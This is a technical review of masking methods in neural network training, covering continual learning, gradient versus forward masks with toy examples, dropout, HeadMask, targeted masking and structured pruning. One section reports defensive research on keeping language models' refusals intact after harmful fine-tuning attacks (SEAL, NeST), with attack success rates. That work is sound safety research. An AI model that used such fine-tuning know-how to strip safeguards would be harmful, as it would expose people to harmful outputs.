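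| | SPG (soft) | HAT (hard, units) | WSN (hard, weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 67.7 | 62.8 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 75.9 | 71.8 | 76.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | 48.4 | 45.5 | 47.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 tasks | 59.1 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| ImageNet, 100 tasks | 58.1 | 45.3 | 51.9 |
| Average | 61.8 | 55.4 | 60.7 |
| Forward transfer | +7.5 | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| Backward transfer | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

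Forward transfer is the accuracy on a task right after learning it, minus the accuracy of a separate network trained on that task alone. Backward transfer is the forgetting rate with the sign reversed. SPG lost an average of 4 points of accuracy per task to forgetting, while the hard masks lost none. SPG still performed better overall because it learned new tasks better.

The hard masks did better than SPG on CIFAR-100. WSN beat SPG with both 10 and 20 tasks, and PathNet, which freezes whole paths through a network, beat SPG with 10 (69.1). SPG's clearest win over WSN was on the sequence of 100 tasks.

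Besides using soft masks, SPG differs from HAT by masking single weights instead of whole units, measuring importance differently and leaving the forward pass unchanged. Like HAT, WSN uses hard masks and isolates sub-networks in the forward pass, yet it closes 5.3 points of the 6.4-point gap between HAT and SPG. The choice of which weights to freeze may therefore matter more than whether the mask is soft.

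Konishi and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the hard masks mainly to lost capacity, but their figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. HAT trailed SPG by 7.4 points on TinyImageNet with 20 tasks, where it had frozen 38.6% of the weights by the end, but by only 4.1 points on CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, where it had frozen 99.6%.

They also report that SPG had blocked only 6.3% of the weights after 100 ImageNet tasks, compared with 99.9% for HAT. This count includes only weights with an importance of exactly 1, so it leaves out a weight with an importance of 0.99, even though that weight learns at a hundredth of the normal speed.

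One of their comparisons does isolate the effect of the soft mask, but it compares the mask with a penalty rather than a hard mask. When they used SPG's importance scores in the penalty of elastic weight consolidation, average accuracy on the same five sequences was 54.6%, against 61.8% with the soft mask. This supports the view that slowing each weight's updates directly works better than a penalty.

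### Softening only the gradient mask

Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, came closest to a clean test of soft against hard. They kept HAT's forward gates and changed only the gradient mask. Where HAT multiplies the gradient of an occupied weight by 0, AdaHAT multiplies it by

factor = r / (n + r)

The number n is roughly how many earlier tasks use the weight, so weights used by more tasks change less. The number r grows as fewer free units are left for new tasks, but it never exceeded 0.00001 in the main experiments.

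The main test was a sequence of 20 tasks in which the network had to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task.

| | HAT | AdaHAT |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy at the end | 67.64 | 79.90 |
| Forward transfer | −30.54 | −2.49 |
| Backward transfer | −0.11 | −14.68 |

The soft mask preserved earlier abilities much worse than the hard one, HAT. It had the higher average only because HAT had so few free weights left for the later tasks. In a longer run of 50 tasks, HAT was slightly ahead until about the eighth task, when it had used nearly all its free weights and its average began to fall steeply. Serrà and colleagues had expected a tradeoff like this, noting that mask values between 0 and 1 allow weights to be reused but cause some forgetting.

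HAT probably ran out of capacity sooner than it had to because Wang and colleagues set the strength of its penalty on new units to 0.1, the bottom of the range Serrà and colleagues recommend and well below their usual 0.75. With a stronger penalty, AdaHAT would have overtaken HAT later, though HAT might also have been less accurate on the first tasks.

Wang and colleagues describe AdaHAT's updates to occupied weights as extremely small, but they trained with Adam and scaled the gradient before passing it to the optimizer. For a steady gradient of 0.002, the mask factors would produce the following speeds under Adam's usual settings.

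| Mask factor | Speed under plain gradient descent | Speed under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 67% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 17% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.00001% | 2% |

This would explain how such small factors could cause almost 15 points of forgetting, and why the method is so sensitive to them. When Wang and colleagues made the factors ten times larger, forgetting rose sharply, and when they made them ten times smaller, accuracy began to drop after about 15 tasks. Factors of this size are probably useful only because they bring the gradient down to the scale of Adam's ε. Under plain gradient descent, they would effectively freeze the weights they scale.

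Wang and colleagues also tried factors that ignored importance, either random or fixed at 0.000001. These gave average accuracies of 66.43% and 68.08%, not meaningfully better than HAT, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a soft mask needs good guidance. However, the figures for these two runs are inconsistent. The runs reportedly learned each task almost as well as a separate network and forgot almost nothing, which would put their average accuracy near 96%.

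On a sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks with a larger network, ResNet-18, HAT had a backward transfer of −45.59. A method that blocks all updates to occupied weights should not forget this much, and Wang and colleagues give no reason. One possible cause is that ResNet-18 normally contains normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the data. Training updates these averages without using gradients, so a gradient mask cannot protect them.

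### Protecting refusal during later training

New training can also erase a language model's ability to refuse harmful requests. One could try to prevent this by shielding the neurons behind that ability. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea in mixture-of-experts models. In each layer of these models, a router picks a few of many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token.

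SEAL trains a small add-on to the shared experts so that the model favors safe answers over harmful ones. A variant, SEAL++, also penalizes changes that affect existing safety neurons, which are typically 1% to 3% of the neurons in a shared expert. This penalty is a soft shield, but it works through the loss rather than a gradient mask. Meng and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning each model on 300 harmful examples. The attack success rates afterwards, in percent, were as follows.

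| Model | No defence | SEAL | SEAL++ (with shield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek | 94.1 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| GLM | 77.8 | 48.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.2 | 47.1 | 33.8 |

The safety training helped every model, but the shield made two of them more resistant and two less resistant. On average, the shield lowered the success rate of harmful requests by only about 1 percentage point, from 64.2% to 63.1%. With or without it, at least a third of these requests succeeded on every model.

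The shield in SEAL++ was active only during the safety training, not during the attack. A mask that stayed on during later fine-tuning might do better, but anyone who has the weights could train without it, because it would be part of the training program rather than the model. It could still help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, or a user who wants to keep the refusals. Even then, the inputs to the shielded neurons could drift, and the choice of which parameters to shield differed between the datasets that Li and colleagues compared.

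*NeST* does the opposite, training the safety neurons and freezing everything else. This hard mask protects the model's general abilities while refusal can still improve. Safety neurons with similar activity share a single update, so there are only about 400,000 trainable values on average. On text models, NeST cut the average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) from 44.5% to 1.1%.

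NeST can also repair refusal after other training has weakened it. Ten models fine-tuned for other purposes had an average attack success rate of 53.8%. Training the safety neurons that NeST had found in the original models lowered that rate to 0.8%. For a developer who controls the model, this may be more practical than a shield, since it does not require control over the fine-tuning. It does not protect against someone who downloads the model and retrains it, and NeST is meant to defend only against attackers who send prompts.

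Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, also train only safety neurons, in models that accept both images and text. They keep the original weights fixed and learn a correction to them, using a hard gradient mask that allows changes only in the rows belonging to safety neurons. In the standard set-up for such corrections, every row starts with no effect. Momentum and weight decay can still move a frozen weight, but the rows blocked by this mask have no momentum and nothing for weight decay to shrink, so they stay unchanged.

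In a Qwen model, the method reduced the success rate of harmful requests that rely mainly on an image from about 31% to 6%. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer worked less well. Before this training, silencing the safety neurons had raised the success rate to 51%. Training that strengthens refusal only in these neurons does not push the rest of the network to learn it.

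## What changes when a unit's output is reduced as well?

A gradient mask changes how fast a unit learns, but the rest of the network still receives the same output from it. A forward mask reduces that output during training with a gate, g. The gate also scales down the gradient to the unit's own weights and usually makes the network's answer worse, so the other units have a larger error to correct.

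### Both effects in one example

Let w be one of the unit's weights and o its output. The rest of the network receives g × o, so by the chain rule

gradient of w = (gradient at the gated output) × g × (change in o per change in w)

The first factor depends on the network's remaining error, and the second is the gate, g. The gate also scales the gradients of the weights that later units apply to this output, and the part of any earlier unit's gradient that passes through this unit. Gradients that reach other units by other routes are not scaled by g, so of the two factors, only the error affects them.

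The smallest network that shows this has two units. Each has a single weight and a constant input of 1, so its output equals its weight. With weights a and b, and a gate on the first unit, the network computes

y = g × a + b

The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − 1)². Suppose training has already brought a to 0.9 and left b at 0. The gradient is g × (y − 1) for a and y − 1 for b. Both gradients are negative or zero here, so neither weight falls. The table gives the sizes of the gradients.

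| Gate on a | Output | Error | Gradient to a | Gradient to b | a's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.775 | 0.194 | 0.775 | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Silencing a makes the gradient to b ten times as large and stops a from learning. The soft gate nearly doubles the gradient to a, the unit it suppresses, because the error grows by a larger factor than the gate reduces the gradient. Any gate between 0.11 and 1 increases a's gradient here. Only a's share of the total gradient falls, so a soft gate is a poor way to protect a unit's weights from change.

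Under Adam, the weights a and b take steps of the same size. The gradient to a is always a quarter of the gradient to b, but Adam cancels constant factors.

In classifiers and language models, the gradient at the correct answer's score is the probability of that answer minus 1. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.99, the size of this gradient is 0.01. If silencing an important head lowers the probability to 0.5, the gradient grows fiftyfold, to a size of 0.5. But if backup heads hold the probability at 0.98, the gradient only doubles and still pushes the other units only weakly to change.

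### Where training ends

The next table continues the example, using small steps of plain gradient descent until the weights stop changing. Its last two columns give the output when a is silent and when a is fully on.

| Training | Final a | Final b | Output without a | Output with a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Gradient mask of 0.1 on a, no gate | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1 |
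| Gate of 0.25 on a | 1.082 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 1.81 |
| Gate of 0 on a | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Masked (g = 0) and unmasked passes together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with a frozen at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.45 |

The gradient mask protects a, but a's output still covers 0.9 of the target, so b has only the remaining 0.1 to learn and doesn't become a backup. Only the forward masks, which reduce a's output, train b to do what a already does.

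Lifting a forward mask can make the output overshoot. While a is masked, b learns to produce the whole target, and lifting the mask adds a's 0.9 to that. The loss is then 0.405, up from 0.005 before this training. The soft gate causes a similar problem, partly because a grows to compensate for its gate. Under Adam, a would grow to 1.52 and b to 0.62, so the output would be 2.14 after the gate is lifted.

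Training on masked and unmasked passes together avoids the overshoot, but it drives the original unit, a, toward zero. The output must equal 1 both with and without a, and in a simple sum this is only possible if b = 1 and a = 0. The function has then moved to b, and a no longer works as a second copy. At a learning rate of 0.01, with each step averaging one masked and one unmasked pass, a is still 0.62 and b is 0.61 after 300 steps. After 1,000 steps, a is 0.16 and b is 0.90. Freezing a prevents this decline, but b then settles at a value that makes the output 0.45 too low in the masked passes and 0.45 too high in the unmasked ones.

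A network whose output saturates can learn a backup. If y cannot exceed 1, the unmasked passes stop producing gradients once a and b together reach 1, while the masked passes continue to train b. Training then ends with a at about 0.9 and b at 1, and the output is correct with or without a. Whether mixed passes produce a backup or only move the function from a to b therefore depends on how the rest of the network combines the two signals.

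The emptying comes from variation in the gate, and not from its low value. If the gate changes from pass to pass with an average of μ and a variance of σ², then

average loss = ½(μ × a + b − 1)² + ½ × σ² × a²

The second term penalizes a, but not b, for being unreliable. A constant gate has no variance, so it leaves a in place and causes overshoot instead.

### A gradient mask and a forward mask on the same task

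In ordinary training, the unit that learns first can keep others from learning, as a does to b. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this for features, meaning patterns in the data that help predict the answer. Once a network has learned one feature, the examples it gets right with that feature contribute little gradient, so other useful features may never develop. In a toy task with two classes of points on a plane, the network ignored vertical position after a small shift in the data let it separate the classes by horizontal position alone.

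Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of mask against this problem in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*. Their networks classify videos using two branches, which in most tests handle sound and images. The branches affect each other's updates only through the shared error, and the stronger branch tends to leave the weaker one undertrained. At every step, Wei and colleagues compared how confidently each branch alone predicted the correct class. The gradient mask then slowed learning in the stronger branch, and the forward mask randomly silenced that branch, more often the further ahead it was. The table gives percent accuracy for networks that join the two branches' outputs end to end.

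| Dataset | No mask | Gradient mask | Forward mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotions) | 66.9 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions) | 63.0 | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| UCF-101 (actions, from images and motion) | 80.5 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| VGGSound (events) | 52.7 | 53.6 | 54.1 |

Across these and two other ways of joining the branches, the forward mask gave higher accuracy in eight of twelve comparisons and tied in two. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the gradient mask also added random noise to the updates. Wei and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so the optimiser did not cancel the mask.

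The gradient mask did little for b, but it helped in Wei and colleagues' work because they masked from the start of training. If both a and b start at 0 and a has a gradient mask of 0.1, training ends with a at 0.09 and b at 0.91. A gradient mask can therefore influence which unit learns a function, but it can't do much once a unit has learned it. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) similarly cites a theoretical result that joint training can pass through an early phase that relies on one branch, and that changing the gradients alone cannot fully correct the resulting bias.

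Choosing which branch to hold back is also hard. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) warns that the dominant branch distorts the usual signals of imbalance, such as each branch's loss or the current model's predictions. The confidence ratio that Wei and colleagues used is one such signal.

### Dropout as a random forward mask

Dropout is the most common forward mask. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, where a network does well on its training data but poorly on new data. On each training example, they silenced each hidden unit (one between input and output) with a probability of one half, so that no unit could rely on particular other units being present. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) gives the example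 of a neuron in a digit classifier that might specialise in the vertical line of a "1". When dropout silences that neuron, the network must still recognise the digit. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the best earlier network of the same general type made 160 errors, and dropout reduced this to about 130.

Dropout also overshoots, because twice as many units are active after training as during it. Hinton and colleagues compensated by halving every unit's outgoing weights at the end of training. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes an equivalent method, now the usual one, in which a unit kept with probability p has its output divided by p whenever it is kept. A unit with an output of 3 that is kept half the time then sends either 6 or 0, which still averages 3. This correction can't be applied to a unit that is dropped throughout training, because p is then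 0.

The penalty on unreliable units also appears in work on dropout by Srivastava and colleagues, who derived it for linear regression, where a gate that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a variance of p × (1 − p). In the two-weight example, mixed passes amount to dropout on a alone with p = 0.5. If dropout applies to b as well, the penalty applies to both weights, and training ends with each at 0.67. Randomly masking all units therefore spreads the computation across them, whereas randomly masking only one shifts the computation to the others.

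Dropout can also use soft gates. *Continuous Dropout* (2019) multiplies each unit's output by a random number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average gate is still 0.5, but the variance is 1/12 instead of 1/4, so the penalty in the two-weight example would be a third as large. Srivastava and colleagues tried drawing the multipliers from a bell curve with the same average and variance as ordinary rescaled dropout. The error rate on handwritten digits was 0.95%, compared with 1.08% for hard gates.

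Forcing units to be replaceable uses up capacity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated how many distinct features small networks represent when they learn several simple logical tasks at once. Dropout reduced this number by up to half, most sharply in the narrowest networks. The proposed explanation is that a feature must occupy several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. Srivastava and colleagues argue that making many copies of each unit would be a poor way to cope with dropout, and they expect units to keep learning different things.

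Dropout can also damage what a network has already learned. When Srivastava and colleagues applied it to pretrained networks, it wiped out the information in the pretrained weights if the learning rate was as high as when training from scratch. Smaller learning rates avoided this. One way this loss could happen is that weights are emptied as a was in the two-weight example, but a high learning rate can erase what a network has learned even without a mask.

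Random masks don't always make a network learn alternative features. In the toy task from *Gradient Starvation*, dropout did not get the network to use the vertical position. The network had 500 hidden units, and many of them could probably detect the horizontal position, so silencing a random half would rarely remove that information. This is a reason to mask units by importance rather than at random.

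### HeadMask

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation*, did this with the attention heads of a translation model. Almost half of the heads in their ordinary model made hardly any difference when silenced. Michel and colleagues had found that heads start out about equally important and become unequal during training. Sun and colleagues suspected that some heads happen to get more useful updates early on, the model comes to depend on them, and the other heads then never get enough training. The imbalance also exists in newer designs. *Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models trained on parallel data* (2024) found that, in three language models trained only on translations, 42% to 65% of the heads on average could be silenced with a loss of less than 2 points of BLEU, which measures from 0 to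 100 how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one.

Their method, HeadMask, processes each batch of training sentences twice:

1. Run the batch forward and backward with all heads on, but do not update any weights.
2. Use the gradients to compute each head's importance score, with the formula from Michel and colleagues.
3. Set the gates of the most important heads to 0.
4. Run the same batch forward and backward again, and update the weights using this pass.

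In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues masked 18 of the model's 144 heads. Each mask lasts for one batch. The extra pass roughly doubles the computation. A second version skips the scoring and masks 18 random heads in every batch, which makes it a form of dropout on whole heads.

HeadMask rescores the heads each time, so no head has to stay masked for long. In the two-weight example, the rule would first mask a and train b. Once b overtook a, it would mask b and train a, alternating until both reached 1. Because no update comes from a pass with both units on, neither unit empties, but the output with both on would be 2. The overshoot should be much smaller with 18 of 144 heads masked. If all heads contributed equally and their outputs added up, turning them all on would raise the total by 14%. Sun and colleagues don't describe any rescaling to correct for this, but most of their translations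 still improved.

The table gives BLEU scores after training with no heads masked, the most important heads masked, or random heads masked. The Chinese row is an average over three test sets.

| Translation | No masking | Important heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 44.39 | 44.76 | 45.08 |
| Romanian to English | 32.17 | 32.95 | 32.85 |
| Vietnamese to English | 26.49 | 26.36 | 26.85 |
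| Turkish to English | 17.29 | 17.48 | 17.56 |
| English to Romanian | 31.98 | 32.47 | 32.64 |
| English to Vietnamese | 28.07 | 28.06 | 28.46 |
| English to Turkish | 15.74 | 16.10 | 16.16 |

Masking important heads raised the score by an average of 0.3 points, and masking random heads raised it by 0.5. Random masking did better in every direction except Romanian to English. The differences are small, and Sun and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between runs, so the result for any single direction is weak evidence. Still, random masking beat the unmasked model in all seven directions, which would be unlikely if it had no effect, but the case for targeting important heads is much weaker.

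Masking important heads did spread importance clearly more evenly than masking random heads. The variance of the heads' importance scores fell to between a seventh and a ninth of its usual value with important heads masked, and to about half with random heads masked. Variance also falls when all scores shrink together, so the next table shows the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean.

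| Translation into English from | No masking | Random heads | Important heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 32% | 29% | 16% |
| Romanian | 50% | 40% | 23% |
| Vietnamese | 56% | 47% | 20% |
| Turkish | 50% | 41% | 16% |

By this measure, random masking evened out the heads only a little, while targeted masking cut the relative spread by at least half. The model with more even heads usually did not translate better, so unequal heads may not be the bottleneck Sun and colleagues thought they were. Random masking may have helped by reducing overfitting, as dropout does. Their training sets for every language but Chinese were small, with 133,000 to 608,000 sentence pairs each.

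Sun and colleagues also report that average importance fell, which they interpret as weaker dependence on every individual head. With important heads masked, the average did fall for Chinese and Romanian, but it rose from 17.96 to 18.96 for Vietnamese and from 83.79 to 85.12 for Turkish. Equal importance across heads would not prove that they can replace each other, because a model that needs all 144 heads equally would show the same pattern. More direct evidence is that silencing the important heads after training harmed translation less in the HeadMask models than in the ordinary one.

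### Targeted or random masks

In image classifiers, targeted masks have done better than random ones. In *Excitation Dropout*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018) estimated each neuron's share of the credit for the correct answer and silenced neurons with larger shares more often. In a layer of ten neurons, a neuron with an equal share of 10% is silenced half the time, and one with a share of 30% is silenced 79% of the time. When each method used the best of three dropout rates, accuracy on four datasets was 0.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary dropout. Credit was also spread more widely; on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the largest share for any neuron fell from 1.1% to 0.3%.

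In *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on three of four image styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth. Their method, RSC, silences the one-third of features to which the correct class's score is most sensitive, but only for one-third of the images in each batch. Average accuracy on the unseen style was 85.2% with RSC, 81.2% with random masking and 79.9% with no masking. Huang and colleagues tuned RSC on this same benchmark, which probably inflates its result somewhat.

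RSC's largest gain was on sketches, where accuracy rose from 70.6% to 80.9%. On photographs it fell slightly, from 96.3% to 96.0%. This pattern makes sense if masking trains the network to use more than one cue. Sketches have no colour, so a network that relies on colour needs another cue, such as shape. When the usual cues are present, extra ones add little. Sun and colleagues tested translation on material fairly similar to the training data, so extra cues may have helped their models less.

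HeadMask's strictness may also matter. It masks the 18 most important heads in every update, which Sun and colleagues suspect is too harsh. RSC leaves two thirds of the images unmasked, and in Excitation Dropout even an important neuron is usually active some of the time, so both methods regularly train the network with its most important units switched on. Masking the important heads in only a third of the batches would be a simple test of whether HeadMask's strictness explains the difference.

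## How does masking differ from structured pruning?

HeadMask switches off a translation model's most important attention heads for one batch and then switches them back on. Structured pruning usually picks the least important units and deletes them. Masking a unit has the same effect on the network's output as deleting it, but the masked unit's weights stay in storage, so it can be switched back on.

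### Structured pruning step by step

1. Score every unit in a trained network.
2. Pick the lowest-scoring units, for example the bottom 30%.
3. Delete their weights, which makes the stored matrices smaller.
4. Retrain the smaller network to recover some of the lost performance.

Many methods repeat these steps in small rounds, because the scores go out of date as units are removed. Others skip the retraining, as Michel and colleagues did when they removed attention heads from trained models 10% at a time.

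The weights of a layer form a matrix with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. Deleting a neuron removes its row and the column of the next layer's matrix that multiplies its output. If four inputs feed three neurons, which feed two outputs, the two matrices hold 12 and 6 weights. Deleting one of the three neurons leaves 8 and 4, which removes a third of the weights.

Each deletion shrinks two matrices, so the savings compound. For example, removing 30% of the filters from two successive layers of an image network cuts the second layer's computation by 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, according to the formula in *Soft Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2018).

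An attention head has four blocks of weights. Three compute its queries, keys and values, which determine which tokens the head attends to and what it copies from them. The fourth passes on the result. In GPT-2 small, each block has 768 × 64 weights, so deleting a head removes 196,608 weights. In many newer models, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) therefore removes each key-value head together with all the query heads that use it.

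Pruning can also remove single weights, but this leaves matrices of the same shape with zeros scattered through them. *Soft Masking for Cost-Constrained Channel Pruning* (Humble, Shen and colleagues, 2022) notes that such pruning can remove over 95% of a network's weights without hurting accuracy, but rarely makes the network faster on ordinary hardware.

### A closed gate and a deleted unit

Suppose three neurons output 2, 3 and 4, and a later neuron multiplies these by 1, −1 and 0.5 and adds the results, giving 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. Multiplying the third neuron's output by a gate of 0 changes the sum to 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. Removing the third neuron also gives 2 − 3 = −1, so everything downstream receives the same number.

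The equivalence fails if a later step counts the units. For example, the average of 2, 4 and a gated 0 is 2, but the average of 2 and 4 is 3. The equivalence also requires the gate to act on the unit's final output. A neuron whose incoming weights are all 0 can still output a constant, because most neurons add a trainable number, called a bias, to their weighted sum.

| | Silencing with a gate of 0 | Structured pruning |
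|---|---|---|
| Usual purpose | Make other units learn | Make the network smaller or faster |
| Units chosen | Usually the most important | Usually the least important |
| Unit's weights | Still stored | Deleted |
| Optimiser's averages | Still stored, but fading | Deleted |
| Memory and running time | No saving | Reduced |
| Bringing the unit back | Set the gate to 1 | Needs a saved copy or new training |

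In *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers*, Ameen and Vadera (2026) silenced 14 of GPT-2's 144 heads. These 14 heads hold about 2.2% of the model's weights. They stress that the saved model gets no smaller and that they measured no speedup. A silenced unit takes up even more memory during training, because Adam also stores two running averages for each weight. For one silenced GPT-2 head, the weights and averages together come to almost 590,000 numbers.

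Actually deleting units saves time, though often less than the number of deleted units suggests. When Michel and colleagues deleted half of BERT's attention heads, it processed 17.5% more examples per second in large batches, but only 2% to 3% more in small ones. Deleting heads shrinks only the attention layers, which hold about a third of BERT's weights. Yang He and colleagues removed 41.8% of the computation in the image network ResNet-50, but running time fell by only 29.8%, partly because other operations and data transfers also take time.

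While a unit's gate is at 0, its gradients are 0 and Adam's running averages for it shrink. After 5,000 steps, the average of the squared gradient has fallen to 0.7% of its earlier value. If the gate then opens during training and the gradients return to their old size, the unit's weight updates briefly grow to more than five times their normal size. For a silenced unit to return unchanged, its optimiser state must therefore be preserved as well as its weights.

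### Masks as a step towards removal

A pruning method cannot correct a bad choice after it has deleted a unit, so several methods use masks during training and delete units only at the end.

Soft filter pruning, which He and colleagues introduced, is an early example. After each pass through the training data, it computes the size of every filter (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and sets the weights of the smallest ones to zero, typically 30% in each layer. Training then continues with all filters, so a zeroed filter can regain nonzero weights and a different one may be zeroed after the next pass. *Asymptotic Soft Filter Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), which builds on the method, notes that the number of filters stays the same until the final deletion.

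"Soft" here means only that the choice of filters is temporary. The method sets the selected filters' weights to exactly 0, so a filter loses what it has learned each time it is selected. It can still learn again, because a filter with zero weights receives gradients as long as later layers use its output. A gate of 0 instead keeps the filter's weights but stops them from learning.

He and colleagues used this method to train ResNet-50 from scratch and reached 74.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the full network. When they started from a trained ResNet-50 instead, accuracy fell to 62.1%. The same procedure slightly improved a trained ResNet-101, and they do not explain why it failed on ResNet-50. Choosing filters reversibly therefore does not always prevent a large loss of accuracy.

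Humble and colleagues also use channel masks that are exactly 0 or 1, but the masks multiply the stored weights instead of overwriting them. In the backward pass, the method passes gradients to the stored weights as if every mask were 1, so a masked channel keeps learning and can return with its weights intact. When Humble and colleagues left out a step that stabilises training, permanent pruning gave lower accuracy than masking at high pruning ratios. This is fairly direct evidence that permanence itself lowers accuracy, since the masks were exactly 0 or 1 in both versions.

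Silencing many channels at once makes the gradients very large, which raises the importance scores of all channels, including the silenced ones. The next selection restores those channels and silences others, so the masks can swing back and forth. To prevent this, the stabilising step scales down each layer's signal in proportion to the share of channels still active.

#### P3B

Glandorf and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Pruning by Block Benefit*, use graded masks for transformers that classify images. Their method, P3B, first measures how much each block of the network improves the classification, and allows more useful blocks to keep more of their channels. Within a block, it ranks the channels by

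score = (mask × derivative of the loss with respect to the mask)²

A mask of exactly 0 would give every silenced channel a score of 0, so the scores could not be used to choose which channels to bring back first. P3B avoids this by passing each channel's rank through a sigmoid, which never reaches 0. The last channel within the budget gets a mask of 0.5. The table shows masks for channels ranked up to two places above or below it, at an illustrative starting sharpness and at five times that value.

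| Place relative to the cutoff | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early mask | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Sharper mask | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

If a block becomes more useful later in training, its budget grows and the best of its silenced channels return. If the budget stays the same, a silenced channel has a harder time replacing an active one, because the score includes the mask. With the early masks, a channel at −2 needs a derivative more than seven times as large as that of a channel at +2 to overtake it. With the sharper masks, the derivative must be about 22,000 times as large, so the choice is practically final well before deletion.

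Training has four stages: warming up, gradually reducing the budget, pushing the masks towards 0 and 1, and fine-tuning after the masked parts are removed. On ImageNet, the DeiT-B model lost 70% of its parameters, while its accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.2%.

Glandorf and Rosenhahn also tried freezing the model's weights until the deletion. They removed 75% of the parameters of a smaller model, DeiT-T. On ImageNet, which the model had already been trained on, accuracy was 59.1% with frozen weights and 61.7% with trainable ones. On CIFAR-100, which was new to the model, it was 69.8% and 82.3%, respectively. They attribute the larger gap to deeper blocks, which become useful for a new task only late in training and are therefore underrated if the parameters to delete are chosen early. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the trainable model also had more time to adapt to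 the task and the masks.

#### Differentiable transportation pruning

In *Differentiable Transportation Pruning*, Li, van Gemert and colleagues (2023) aimed to prune a network to an exact size. Their method gives every filter a trainable importance score and treats the choice of filters as a transport problem. Each score must move to 0 or 1, with exactly k moving to 1, and the total squared distance moved must be as small as possible. The solution moves the k highest scores to 1.

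A small change in a score usually changes nothing in this plan, so it provides no useful gradient. The method therefore adds a term that rewards undecided plans, with a strength ε. The solution then has a simple form:

mask = sigmoid((2s + c) / ε)

All filters in the layer share the same number c, which is set so that the masks add up to k. Suppose four filters have the scores below and the layer may keep two of them.

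| Importance score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask with ε = 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Mask with ε = 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Mask with ε = 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of masks adds up to 2. The method effectively lowers ε as training goes on, so the masks begin soft and end hard. In one run, a filter's mask rose to 1, moved back and forth between 0 and 1, then settled at 1. Training the masks added about 0.5% to the training time. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.6% with less than half the computation.

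As the filters' masks approached 0, weight decay shrank their weights towards zero too. At the learning rate and decay setting of the ImageNet experiments, the weights of a filter with no other gradient would shrink by over 99% in about ten passes through the data. This is convenient if the filter is going to be deleted, but it would defeat the purpose of a mask meant to preserve a unit for later.

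### What removal does to language models

Many recent studies of pruned language models set weights or outputs to zero instead of deleting them, relying on the equivalence between the two. They also skip the retraining, so they measure the immediate damage. The usual measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

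In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed heads or neurons from GPT-2 small, which had a perplexity of 11.5 on simple stories before the removal.

| Units removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with the smallest weights | 23 | 41 | 84 |
| Random heads | 140 | 141 | 538 |
| Neurons with the smallest weights | 75 | 262 | 18,934 |
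| Random neurons | 102 | 300 | 1,126 |

Selecting by size helped greatly with heads, but with neurons at 70% it did far worse than random selection. One possible reason is that random selection removed the same share from every layer, while selecting by size ranked all the neurons together and may have nearly emptied some layers.

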